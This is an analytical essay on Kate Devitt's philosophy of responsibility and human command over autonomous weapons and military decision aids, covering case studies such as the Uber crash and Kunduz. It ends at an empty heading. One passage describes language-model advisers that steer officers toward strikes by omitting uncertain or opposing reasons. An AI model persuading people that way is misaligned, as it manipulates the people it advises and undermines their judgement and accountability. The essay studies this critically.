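# Kate Devitt on human control and responsibility in military AI

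## The dispute over autonomous weapons and where Devitt stands

Kate Devitt is an Australian philosopher and cognitive scientist who studies how armed forces can use artificial intelligence and still know who is responsible for the results. She now works under the name S. Kate Conroy and runs Australia's AI Safety Institute, but she published her main papers on weapons as Devitt. Those papers are part of a dispute among diplomats, soldiers and campaigners, now more than a decade old, over whether a machine may select and attack a target without a human making that choice. Campaigners want a treaty to ban such weapons, while some militaries and arms companies want to field them. Devitt argues that it must be possible to hold some human fairly responsible for whatever the weapon does, but that this person need not control it at every moment.

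### The terms of the dispute

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, takes this definition from the US Department of Defense. The definition is broad because a weapon counts as autonomous even when an operator is watching and could override it. It covers both a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles on its own and a drone that hunts vehicles while out of radio contact. Devitt infers that every autonomous weapon has some interval, from t_m to t_n, in which it acts with no human intervening.

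A decision aid leaves the decision with a human, at least formally. The software sorts sensor data, flags an object or recommends a target, and a person accepts or rejects its output. Much of Devitt's practical work has concerned such tools.

Both technologies raise the worry of what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and no human can fairly be held responsible. For example, a weapon might carry out an attack that the programmer did not foresee, the commander did not specifically order, and the operator had no chance to stop. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, writing about learning machines in general, and Robert Sparrow raised the same worry about weapons in 2007.

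This worry led to the demand for "meaningful human control", meaning that humans should keep enough control over the use of force to be responsible for it. The British disarmament group Article 36 introduced the phrase into the debate in 2013. Diplomats soon adopted it, partly because it let them agree on a principle while disagreeing about how much control is enough. The group is named after Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check the legality of any new weapon, a procedure known as a weapons review. Devitt's chapter opens with an earlier formulation, from the philosopher Peter Asaro in 2012. Asaro wanted the person who verifies a target and starts an attack to have time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and to be accountable for the result. Time to deliberate is the condition that autonomous weapons make hardest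 to meet, and Devitt builds her proposal around it.

### Devitt's career and interests

Devitt earned a doctorate in philosophy at Rutgers University in the United States in 2013. According to her Queensland University of Technology staff biography, *Kate Devitt*, she was a social and ethical robotics researcher at the Defence Science and Technology Group, the Australian defence department's research body, from 2018 to 2021. From 2020 to 2023 she was chief scientist of Trusted Autonomous Systems, a research centre that brought defence, industry and universities together to develop military and civilian robots. She led its work on ethics, law and assurance. She also joined a NATO research group on meaningful human control and holds an adjunct post at the University of Queensland.

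Since 2023 she has worked mostly in government. She advised Queensland on AI safety and, as a reservist, became the Royal Australian Air Force's lead for responsible AI. ABC News (2026) reported in May that she had started as the first general manager of the AI Safety Institute, which sits within the federal industry department and has A$29.9 million over four years, and that she was keeping the Air Force role. For the Air Force, she has worked on an AI system she called "a helper, not a decider", the first to run live aboard its P-8A Poseidon patrol aircraft.

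Devitt's biographies from QUT and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (*S. Kate Conroy*) list no post with a weapons maker, but she has less direct ties to the arms industry. In a Queensland Museum profile, she describes helping two local companies, Skyborne Technologies and Cyborg Dynamics Engineering, build an ethical and legal framework for Athena AI, a military decision aid. She says the framework gave them a business advantage, including sales abroad. Declassified Australia's *Killing by Algorithm* (2023), a critical account of arms projects supported by Trusted Autonomous Systems, reports that Cyborg Dynamics has also built an uncrewed ground vehicle called the Warfighter.

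Devitt has a professional stake in the idea that responsible military AI is possible. Defence bodies have employed her to help make it so, and she has directed a consultancy, Augmented Decisions, that helps organisations adopt responsible AI. She does separate her own views from her employers'. *Ethics Uplift* (Devitt, 2021), the slides for her 2021 talk to an Australian Army conference, carries a notice that the opinions are hers and not the government's. Still, the questions she asks fit her career, as she writes much more about how to deploy a system responsibly than about which systems nobody should deploy.

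### The case for a ban

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants new law to keep humans in control of the use of force and to ban some autonomous weapons. The disarmament group SafeGround has coordinated its Australian branch. The coalition's practical objections are that a machine may mistake a civilian for a fighter and that its errors may fall hardest on groups poorly represented in its training data. It also objects morally to what it calls digital dehumanisation. It argues that a weapon that picks out people from sensor readings treats a human life as a pattern to match, and that better sensors would not change this.

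Swarms, groups of connected weapons that move together as they find targets, add to the practical worry. Declassified Australia points to the Australian company DefendTex, which makes a small attack drone supplied to Ukraine and has been developing swarms. Without limits on where a swarm may go and for how long, operators would struggle to control it, and the risk to civilians would grow.

Critics also make an argument about speed, which Devitt takes seriously. Decisions in war are speeding up while human thinking stays at the same pace. If that continues, people will understand less and less of what their machines are doing, and will lose moral and legal responsibility as well.

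The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, asks for something narrower. According to Devitt, it would ban autonomous weapons that select people as targets and use force against them, as well as any whose effects their users cannot adequately predict. It wants humans to supervise other autonomous weapons effectively and be able to step in and switch them off in time. Under rules like these, a navy could keep its missile-defence gun, but an army could not release a drone to find and attack soldiers on its own.

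### The case for fielding them

Speed is also an argument for autonomy. A crew under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, and a cyber attack can leave even less time. Militaries answer critics by pointing out that they have lawfully used software to control weapons for more than forty years. Arms companies now sell "kill chain acceleration", which means making every step from finding a target to striking it faster than humans can think.

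One operator cannot steer several hundred drones the way a pilot flies a single aircraft. Devitt draws on the Australian strategist Mick Ryan, who expects conventional forces to fight alongside large numbers of autonomous systems. She adds that constant supervision can also fail when a machine is too slow for a human overseer, a problem that discussions of speed tend to hide. An uncrewed submarine on a long patrol may do almost nothing for weeks, and a human who has to watch it continuously will stop paying attention.

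Another argument for autonomous weapons is precision. Software can combine infrared, hyperspectral and other data that people cannot see, and in principle it could identify targets more reliably than a tired soldier. Supporters conclude that autonomous weapons might comply better with international humanitarian law, which requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate civilian harm. Whether engineers build weapons that do so depends on what militaries pay for.

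Militaries also say that training can speed up ethical decisions, as it speeds up a pilot's reactions. Devitt accepts this only for trained, intuitive responses. Slow, reflective reasoning does not speed up, and she thinks responsibility for lethal force requires some of it, so she proposes doing that reasoning earlier.

### The treaty talks, Australia and the battlefield

States have argued about autonomous weapons mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible instrument. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that support for negotiating on the basis of the group's draft grew from 42 countries in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later.

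The convention's review conference in Geneva was to decide whether negotiations would begin, but it ended before dawn on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened. A clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, other delegations had added alternatives to each of its operative words. The majority then made concessions through Friday night, until the draft offered only an "instrument" of uncertain legal force. At about two in the morning, it still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which lets either Russia or the United States veto anything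 binding.

Even so, many states supported a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 halfway through the conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that more than 100 were pushing for a new law. Supporters can now take the matter to a forum where no single state has a veto, but the states most likely to build these weapons could stay out of any resulting treaty.

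Australia has been willing to support UN statements on autonomous weapons but wary of a prohibition. *ADF unveils robotic and autonomous weapons amid calls for stronger ethical guidelines* (Manuel, 2024) reports that Australia supported a UN resolution on AI weapons, while its Human Rights Commissioner raised concerns about the military's own plans. The title of Sian Powell's *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban* describes the country's opposition to a ban. For legal control, the government relies on weapons reviews within what it calls a system of control, a chain of checks from design to use. In December 2025 it announced A$1.4 billion for a first operational fleet of the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft that flies with crewed fighters. In evidence included in the Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into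 the Joint Force*, an Air Force commander called the aircraft semi-autonomous and said that a person always stays involved.

The use of autonomous weapons in combat has moved ahead of diplomacy, though it is hard to say how far. The Strategist's *I, Killer Robot* cites reports that Ukraine used Saker Scout quadcopters in limited strikes on Russian forces without human oversight. When the Geneva talks failed, the director of Stop Killer Robots said that armies were already deploying autonomous weapons technology, including AI in targeting. Outsiders can rarely confirm such reports, because a drone that chooses its own target can look the same on video as one steered by a pilot. Telling them apart requires access to the software and the records of who authorised what.

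### From control to command

Readers have to infer Devitt's position in this dispute from her papers and talks. In her remarks for a Red Cross conference in October 2024, she directly addresses the ethics and regulation of autonomous weapons but never mentions Stop Killer Robots. The remarks were published in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems* under her present name, as Conroy (2024).

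Devitt makes her fullest argument in the 2023 chapter. She contrasts the Red Cross's demand for control with the military's experience of automated weapons, and asks whether fast machines can be under meaningful human control. She says this depends on what "meaningful" and "control" mean, and that she will not settle the question. She turns instead to responsibility, and proposes thinking of meaningful human control as meaningful human command. A commander answers for how a force uses its weapons "without necessarily requiring constant direct control". Commanders have always worked this way with soldiers, whom they send out of sight with orders and limits.

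One weakness of the analogy is that a soldier can understand the purpose behind an order, notice that the situation has changed and refuse, while a weapon acts within whatever limits its designers and commander managed to specify. Devitt knows this, so she asks for more than an ordinary order. She does not promote any specific use of autonomous weapons, but says that where a military judges one justified, after simulation, training and expert advice a commander must first authorise the weapon's behaviour in a written document she calls an advance control directive.

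Devitt's position concedes much to the military side. She accepts that a weapon may act during a period when nobody can intervene, whereas the Red Cross wants a human able to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. She also agrees that autonomous weapons could comply with the law better than humans do. She concedes to the critics that rank does not automatically make a commander responsible. A commander who lacks knowledge, freedom or the ability to act is not responsible, even if listed as responsible on paper. She also leaves open whether autonomous systems can ever be predictable enough to satisfy the law and ethics.

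Devitt does not settle which uses of autonomous weapons are justified. She states that her chapter does not specify prohibitions or operational limits, and it does not rule out attacks on people. Two governments could follow her procedure with equal care and reach opposite conclusions about whether using a drone that hunts infantry is justified. For the Red Cross, that is the main question. Devitt leaves it to the militaries and states that would use the weapon, and they have the most to gain from a permissive answer.

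Devitt comes closer to a view on regulation in her conference remarks, where she is doubtful about it. She lists five obstacles: lightly regulated companies supply much of the technology, the systems differ widely, terms such as "predictability" are open to interpretation, rich and poor forces face different ethical problems, and the technology changes quickly. She recommends better weapons reviews, closer monitoring of military decisions, and work through existing international declarations, none of which is binding. But most of the obstacles she lists would hinder these measures too. For example, a weapons reviewer also has to decide what counts as predictable enough for systems that keep changing.

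Her point about predictability is stronger than the others on the list. She argues that humans who were fully in the loop caused some of the most shocking AI-enabled harm to civilians in current wars. They planned the attacks, and the AI did what they asked. A rule that only requires a human to approve each strike would have prevented none of that harm. A human's presence is therefore a poor measure of whether force is under responsible control, though this does not mean that removing the human is safe.

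In the same remarks she divides people's horror at these weapons into three fears: that machines will have minds of their own, that humans will drop out of the decision, and that machines will decide badly. She replies that humans design and deploy every such system, that the law already holds commanders responsible for their weapons, and that careful engineering can make a weapon reliable within a narrow range of tasks. She says that if the weapons are monstrous, the monsters are us. These replies don't answer the campaign's complaint about dehumanisation, which concerns what happens to the person targeted, because a commander who accepts full responsibility for a reliable weapon has still let a machine pick out a human being to kill.

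### Why she does not refuse military AI

Devitt's sharpest criticism of military AI and her support for it both rest on her view that AI amplifies whatever priorities its makers give it. Devitt (2022) warns that decision systems can push decent soldiers into choices they do not really make and then leave them with the blame, but she says in the same chapter that she is not rejecting AI as such. If engineers spend their time labelling tanks and launchers and almost none labelling hospitals, the system will be good at finding things to attack and poor at identifying what to spare. Engineers could instead make a system that is good at identifying what to spare, but militaries have so far shown little interest in paying for one.

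Devitt cites Larry Lewis and colleagues at the Center for Naval Analyses, an American defence research organisation, for evidence that AI could protect civilians. They examined more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations had harmed civilians, identified twelve pathways that led to the harm, and proposed four uses of AI that could reduce it. The study counts against the assumption that keeping AI out of war keeps civilians safer, since people can make lethal mistakes without it.

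The study gives less support to autonomous weapons. Software that warns a crew that a family has walked into the target area is a decision aid, and it would remain legal under a treaty banning weapons that select and attack people on their own. A government could therefore adopt every protective use of that kind and still vote for the ban. The study helps Devitt against someone who would refuse all military AI, but the Red Cross could accept its findings without changing its position. The four promising uses also remain proposals until a military has tried them in the field and compared civilian harm with and without them.

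## When an operator working with AI can fairly be held responsible

Devitt argues that approving a strike with the help of a decision aid doesn't always make an operator responsible for it, because the software can leave them formally in charge while taking away what would make it fair to blame them. She makes this argument in a chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (Schraagen, 2024), a book that grew out of a workshop for the Dutch defence ministry.

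### Three conditions and how software defeats them

Devitt sets three conditions for moral responsibility. The person must have agency over the decision, which means being free to apply their own judgement. They must know the situation they are deciding about. They must also be able to act on their intentions while events are under way. In her 2021 army talk, Devitt's third condition was instead that the situation carry some ethical risk. The newer version is stricter, because an officer may know that a strike is wrong and be free to object, yet have no way to stop it in time. Ignorance normally excuses a person, but Devitt makes an exception for people who keep themselves uninformed.

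Knowledge is probably the easiest of these to lose. In Devitt's medical example, developers trained a model during the Covid-19 pandemic on scans of patients, some standing and some lying down. Those lying down were more likely to be seriously ill, so the model learned to predict severe illness from a person's position. A doctor who saw only the prediction would not have known this. An officer under fire has even less chance of catching such an error, especially when a targeting tool relies on data that people cannot see.

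Agency is harder to assess, because a commander can nearly always refuse a recommendation. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, a chapter of the same book, Simpson imagines software that recommends sending a tank where an army would normally send infantry. The advice may be brilliant or foolish, and the commander cannot inspect the reasoning behind it. She may refuse, but if the software was right, she has given up a decisive advantage. To show how an operator can lack capacity, Simpson imagines a ship's gun that must hit 1,000 incoming targets in five seconds and fires only while an operator holds down a button, so the operator approves every shot without time to judge any of them.

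Simpson concludes that responsibility moves to the people and institutions that authorised the system. On this view, a commander who uses it as directed is not to blame, even when its advice was unsurprising. Devitt's conditions don't justify excusing every such commander. A commander with an hour to spare, a second source of intelligence and real freedom to overrule the software could meet all three conditions, whoever approved the system.

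### Bad, mad and cooked apples

When soldiers kill civilians, militaries tend to attribute the deaths to individuals. In a 2013 book on America's wars after 2001, the political scientist Neta Crawford wrote that these explanations involve either "bad apples", who kill civilians on purpose, or "mad apples", who have broken down under the strain of war and can no longer make sound decisions. She thought both explanations drew attention away from deaths that a military routinely causes through its rules of engagement, procedures and training, and then treats as accidents.

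Devitt adds the "cooked apple", a sound, well-meaning soldier whom the surrounding decision system has put in an untenable position. This soldier may take the blame for something outside their control, or be left psychologically damaged by the experience. Devitt describes the unfair blame using Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which means a human who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. Elish found this pattern in aviation, where people kept holding pilots responsible as automated systems took over more of the flying.

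Devitt also follows Crawford in assuming that a military organisation can itself bear moral responsibility. Some philosophers object that an organisation cannot feel guilt or shame. Devitt acknowledges this objection but does not answer it. Her argument could still hold without the assumption, because the people who bought, configured and approved the system could be blamed instead.

### The Uber crash

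Devitt's main case is a civilian one, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed. Devitt regards Vasquez as cooked, because Uber gave her a job that people are known to do badly and she alone took the blame. Much of this is right, but some details differ from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The board reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

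| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches the label between "other" and "vehicle" several times | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes the label to "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes the label to "other" and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
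| 1.2 | Changes the label back to "bicycle", finds it can no longer steer around her, and withholds braking for one second | Looks up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel, with the car at 39 mph |

Each time the software changed its label for Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

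Devitt leaves out the one-second pause in which the software withheld braking, though mentioning it would have helped her argument. Uber's engineers feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they built in the pause to let the driver take over, but the car gave no signal when it began. Devitt says instead that Uber turned down the safety settings because they distracted drivers. The NTSB gives a different reason for the other important change, the loss of the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking: Uber and Volvo thought its radar and brake commands would clash with Uber's system. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

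Uber had also removed the second person from its test cars in September and October 2017, about six months before the crash, though Devitt puts it at a year. The company wanted more cars on the road and thought a new tablet had made the work simple enough for one person. Cameras filmed the drivers, but managers seldom checked the footage. Even so, in under a year they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings.

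All this supports Devitt, but the board still named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show, and she had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. According to Fox News, her lawyers said she was looking at Uber's staff messaging app while the show played. The board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

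By Devitt's conditions, Vasquez was partly responsible. She could have acted, nobody was stopping her from watching the road, and she didn't know about the danger because she had looked away. Uber also bears a large share of the responsibility, because psychologists have known since the 1940s that attention fails in this kind of work. Researchers at that time studied British naval radar operators, who missed more signals the longer they watched. The case is better evidence that blame can be badly divided than that an operator can be blameless.

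Devitt is also wrong to say that a judge found Vasquez solely liable. A county attorney decided not to prosecute Uber, having taken the case "for a charging decision only", according to ABC15's *Yavapai County Attorney clears Uber in deadly self-driving car crash in Tempe*. That was in March 2019, the date of the article Devitt cites. Prosecutors did not charge Vasquez with negligent homicide until September 2020, as the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Uber faced no criminal charges, but it had settled with Herzberg's family long before Vasquez's plea.

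### Kunduz

Devitt's military example is the 2015 American air strike that killed 42 people at a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The US military punished twelve of the sixteen personnel involved, with measures such as reprimands, retraining and removal from command. Devitt objects that nobody higher up took responsibility for the combination of people and technology that led to the attack. Médecins Sans Frontières asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible but never got an answer.

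The Kunduz case fits Devitt's argument only loosely. A general was among those punished, so blame was not limited to the gunship's crew and the soldiers on the ground, and Devitt does not claim that AI chose the target. But the case does show that a military can discipline a dozen people and still not explain the organisation's own part in what happened.

### Feeling too little and feeling too much

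Devitt borrows Aristotle's picture of virtue as a mean between two vices to describe an operator's sense of responsibility, with moral engagement in the middle. At one extreme, some operators disengage and come to see the outcome as the machine's doing. At the other, some suffer moral injury, which is lasting psychological harm from having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates their own moral beliefs.

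Devitt's evidence for the second failure comes mostly from drone crews, who may watch a person closely before killing them. She calls someone who feels the target's humanity intensely an "extreme moral witness". She cites a 2019 air force study in which about 6% of drone pilots had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and research that found more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews than among pilots of crewed aircraft. She also cautions that most drone pilots suffer neither PTSD nor moral injury.

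Greater autonomy could increase or reduce moral injury among operators. Some writers expect fewer moral injuries if machines do the killing. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, argues the opposite. He compares the operator to a Marine company commander, who feels the moral weight of what Marines do out of sight, and suggests that an operator might feel the same about what a drone does. Alexander, a US Navy officer, offers this as theory and has no data on operators.

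Devitt suggests using AI to limit how much disturbing footage each person sees, or to divide the footage among a team. This might protect operators, but it could also reduce the knowledge her second condition requires. If software hides the worst images from an officer assessing a strike, the officer may not learn what the strike did. Devitt leaves each country to decide how much its soldiers should witness, and asks only that it choose a standard and design to meet it.

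### Advice that is easy to accept

Devitt worries especially about large language models because they present advice in the form people absorb most easily. She cites research showing that people accept a tool's output more readily when its presentation suits the way they think, whatever the tool's limitations. A model can give an officer true reasons for a strike while leaving out uncertain ones or reasons against it. The exchange seems like a rational discussion, and the officer may never notice what is missing. Devitt calls this a form of paternalism because the system steers the officer through what it explains and what it omits. More explanation doesn't reliably help, since it can add to the officer's mental load without improving the decision.

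Devitt's example is a 2023 promotional video for Palantir's military AI platform. The company promises guardrails and a secure record of what operators and the AI do. Devitt found no public explanation of how an operator should check the language model's output, even though the operator remains responsible for acting on it.

Testimony from Gaza suggests that operators may check AI recommendations very little in practice. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, quotes a press report on Lavender, software that Israel has used to nominate people as targets. One source said that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was male. On this account, people were approving targets without the time or information to judge them.

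One person's account doesn't establish how many recommendations a less hurried officer would have rejected. Researchers could measure this by giving trained officers some recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many they approve. Neither Devitt nor Bo reports such an experiment.

Deference may also be the right choice. Simpson argues that commanders have a duty to follow their software's advice if the military knows that it helps them win with fewer deaths among their own troops and civilians. Devitt could accept this and still object to how militaries assign blame. If commanders ought to defer, their approval is not an independent check on the software, so it is unfair to treat it as one after a strike goes wrong.

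### Two ways to measure the problem

Devitt proposes two measures that militaries could use before deployment. The first adds questions about responsibility, agency and capability to the critical decision method, an interview technique in which researchers take people back through a decision they made. Interviewers would ask, for instance, when someone stopped feeling free to apply their own considerations and what had changed. The second would use existing tests of situational awareness to assess the remaining condition, knowledge.

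The other measure adapts a workplace-safety scorecard from New South Wales, which employers can use to rate the risks of bringing in AI. Devitt gives military examples of these risks. A surveillance tool built to warn of passing civilians might end up being used to target everyone who moves. Staff might pass on orders drafted by a language model with no way to check them offline. Pilots might fly by hand so rarely that they cannot cope in an emergency. She also cites a 2013 judgment in which the British Supreme Court said that courts will more easily find fault with decisions on training and equipment made before deployment than with choices made in combat.

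Both measures are proposals, and Devitt reports no military trial of either. The interviews would help designers find weak points in a system. If most of a trained crew say they lost control at the same step, designers should look at that step.

Interviews with operators could not establish who was responsible. A disengaged operator may feel nothing and still be at fault, while one with a moral injury may feel guilty about something nobody could have prevented. The persuasion that worries Devitt is even harder to detect in an interview, because an officer persuaded by a model's fluent output may sincerely report having decided freely. People also give inaccurate accounts of themselves. Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, but the NTSB found that she had not touched the tablet near the time of the crash. Interviews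 would be more informative if combined with a test of whether operators catch planted errors.

### When nobody is liable

Devitt fears that the wrong person will take the blame, while many lawyers worry about a responsibility gap, in which nobody is liable. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a soldier who destroys a civilian vehicle in the honest belief that it is a tank has not committed one.

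The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023) thinks that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised human soldier, when real soldiers are biased, frightened and tired. Like other supporters of these weapons, Heller expects them eventually to follow the law better than people do. As Bo summarises the argument, the law already leaves honest mistakes and weapon malfunctions unpunished, so a gap in accountability counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap with human soldiers. If the machines misidentify fewer targets, the gap should be smaller.

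Bo replies that a clean comparison is impossible because militaries mostly combine people with software, so an error often has both human and technical causes, and because there are few statistics on human targeting errors. Bo also does not accept that the existing gap is inevitable. Calling a civilian death a mistake can hide a failure of the whole targeting process, in which the analyst blames the commander's pressure, the commander blames the intelligence, and each feels innocent. Heller's point about relative numbers would still hold if good figures became available. But even a military with a low error rate would still be obliged to find out why the remaining errors happened.

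Both worries can come true after the same strike. Suppose an officer approves a target after 20 seconds, honestly believing it to be lawful, and the strike kills a family. Prosecutors cannot show that the officer, the commander or the programmers intended to attack civilians, so nobody is guilty of a war crime. But the officer, as the person closest to the decision, still takes the blame. The military can reprimand them or end their career without proving criminal intent, and they may feel guilty for years.

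Closing the legal gap could make this worse. Bo expects war-crimes law to rely more on whether someone knowingly took a risk or failed to supervise a system, and warns that courts may wrongly hold operators responsible. Arizona already punishes negligence, and its prosecutors charged the driver whose job was to supervise the car. Devitt's conditions would be a useful safeguard. Before convicting an operator for failing to intervene, a court could ask whether that person had the information, freedom and time to do so.

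## Authorising a weapon's actions in advance

A commander needs time to think about what a weapon may do before taking responsibility for it, but some weapons act too fast to allow that. Suppose a frigate is escorting cargo ships through a strait when six missiles come over the horizon together, skimming the waves 20 kilometres away. They will hit in about a minute, which is too soon for the crew to study each one and decide whether to fire, so the ship's gun selects and engages them on its own. The crew can switch the gun off, but they don't have time to judge each shot.

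Operators have the same difficulty with swarms, because there are too many machines to follow, and with slow machines, because watching them is boring. Devitt adds that operators who cannot keep up may avoid stepping in even when things are going badly, for fear of blame. Slow machines are easier to deal with because, unlike a gun facing six missiles, they can often wait for a person. The Ocius Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance boat, crosses the ocean by itself and switches to remote operation when it needs human oversight, for instance to avoid a collision.

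Careful deliberation cannot be rushed, so Devitt proposes doing it before deployment. She points out that someone who plants a garden still feels responsible for the harvest six months later. A commander who signs an advance control directive could likewise answer later for what the weapon does. Devitt calls the preparation for such a directive "advance control planning".

### The medical model

Devitt takes the idea from medicine. In the 1970s, patients began using advance care directives to refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation if they later became unable to decide. Doctors act on these documents in circumstances the patient could only imagine when writing them, and the patient may die as a result. Devitt sees the documents as a precedent for directing future actions and remaining responsible for them.

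She also borrows a test from medicine for whether a directive is valid. A patient's directive carries more weight if the patient understood the options and discussed them with doctors more than once, and misleading information undermines it. By the same test, if officials show a commander only the facts that favour a deployment, the commander has not freely authorised it and is not morally responsible for it.

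The analogy fails on consent because patients decide what happens to their own bodies, while commanders decide what happens to other people's. Devitt considers a milder version of this objection, that commanders sign without putting themselves at risk, and replies that they risk moral injury and legal responsibility. But the people near the weapon have not consented. A patient's informed refusal is usually enough to justify withholding treatment, whereas a commander's informed signature cannot justify an attack, even if it helps settle who is responsible for it.

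### From simulation to review

Devitt takes the historian Martin van Creveld's list of what commanders do, from collecting information to monitoring results, and proposes that they rehearse all of it in simulation. For the frigate, staff would collect information on the strait's weather and air traffic and on the enemy's likely missiles. Engineers would build a digital copy of the strait, then slow down a simulated attack until the captain could follow each of the gun's choices and decide whether she agreed. For a submarine on a long patrol, they would speed the simulation up.

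Lawyers, engineers, decision scientists, simulation specialists and experienced operators would work through the scenarios with the captain. They would also need to see what happens when the information is bad. Devitt describes a wargaming method that delays or corrupts messages and adds errors to sensor readings, so that units carry out orders their commander did not intend. She suggests that similar tools could test when a commander no longer knows enough to be responsible.

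The team would then turn its findings into limits and trigger conditions. The captain might let the gun fire without approval only during a 12-hour passage, and only at objects that are flying low, heading for the ship and moving faster than any civilian aircraft in the area. The team would check that the software applied these rules correctly, and the captain would sign the directive. During the passage, the gun would compare its sensor readings with the scenarios in the directive, fire only within the directive's limits and record what it did. The captain would then receive the record, and the team would use it to correct the next directive. Devitt expects the first directive for a weapon to take a lot of work and later ones to be quicker, as militaries reuse simulations and documents.

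She suggests nine kinds of content and leaves the specifics to each state. The frigate's entries below are invented.

| Content of the directive | Entry for the frigate's gun |
|---|---|
| 1. General capabilities and weaknesses | Range, rate of fire, radar blind spots, backup power |
| 2. Expected operating conditions | Open water, light rain at most, airliners only at high altitude |
| 3. Authorised missions and limits | Defence against missiles, for 12 hours |
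| 4. Legal and other governing rules | International humanitarian law and the mission's rules of engagement |
| 5. The commander's goals, values and risk preferences | Protect the convoy, but accept some risk to the ship to spare other aircraft |
| 6. Lines of responsibility | The manufacturer for the tracking software, the captain for the firing limits |
| 7. Safety procedures | An officer switches the gun off before a friendly helicopter takes off |
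| 8. Handling of a damaged system | The crew isolate and unload the gun after a malfunction |
| 9. Records | Sensor data, settings and the time of every shot |

The captain would need skills that militaries don't always look for in a commander. Devitt wants someone who can reason about complicated hypothetical situations, estimate probabilities, assess risks and trace how people and machines react to each other. This person must know how the weapon works and what makes it stop, and must be able to give it clear instructions and interpret its reports. Devitt also asks for operational experience, a grounding in ethics, strategy and military history, and the patience to spend many hours in simulation. She thinks courage in the face of danger matters less than it did because the commander would be out of harm's way, though the frigate's captain plainly would not be.

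### Why "95% confidence" is not enough to sign on

Of the skills they need, commanders are most likely to go wrong with probability. In one of Devitt's examples, an uncrewed ground vehicle reports 95% confidence that an enemy truck is ahead. The score measures how well the object matches what the model learned in training, which may differ from what is on the road. In fog, the model might classify every vehicle as a truck. An enemy might also fool it with cardboard wheels.

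An accurate test result can still mislead a commander. In a hypothetical example, testers correctly report that a detector finds 95% of trucks and wrongly flags 10% of other objects. A commander sends it into an area with 1,000 truck-like objects, of which 50 are trucks. On average, it flags 47.5 of the trucks and 95 of the other 950 objects. Only a third of its alerts are right, so a weapon that fired at every alert would attack two other objects for each truck.

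If 500 of the 1,000 objects were trucks, the same detector would flag 475 trucks and 50 other objects, and about 90% of its alerts would be right. Before signing, the commander therefore needs to know how common real targets will be in the area, as well as how often the detector misses them or raises false alarms. If the commander's estimate of how common they are is wrong, good test results will not prevent mistakes.

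A version of this problem arose with US Patriot missile batteries in the 2003 Iraq war. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, US forces expected heavy missile attacks, which would require the batteries to operate with some autonomy. But Iraq launched only nine ballistic missiles during the 30 days of major combat, SpaceNews reports, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, and according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, friendly fire accounted for 18% of the system's engagements.

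The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the military had trained Patriot operators to trust the software, and recommended giving operators more control. A directive stating how much friendly air traffic to expect might have helped, but only if someone had been monitoring the traffic and had restricted the automatic functions when many coalition aircraft were flying.

### When the plan does not fit

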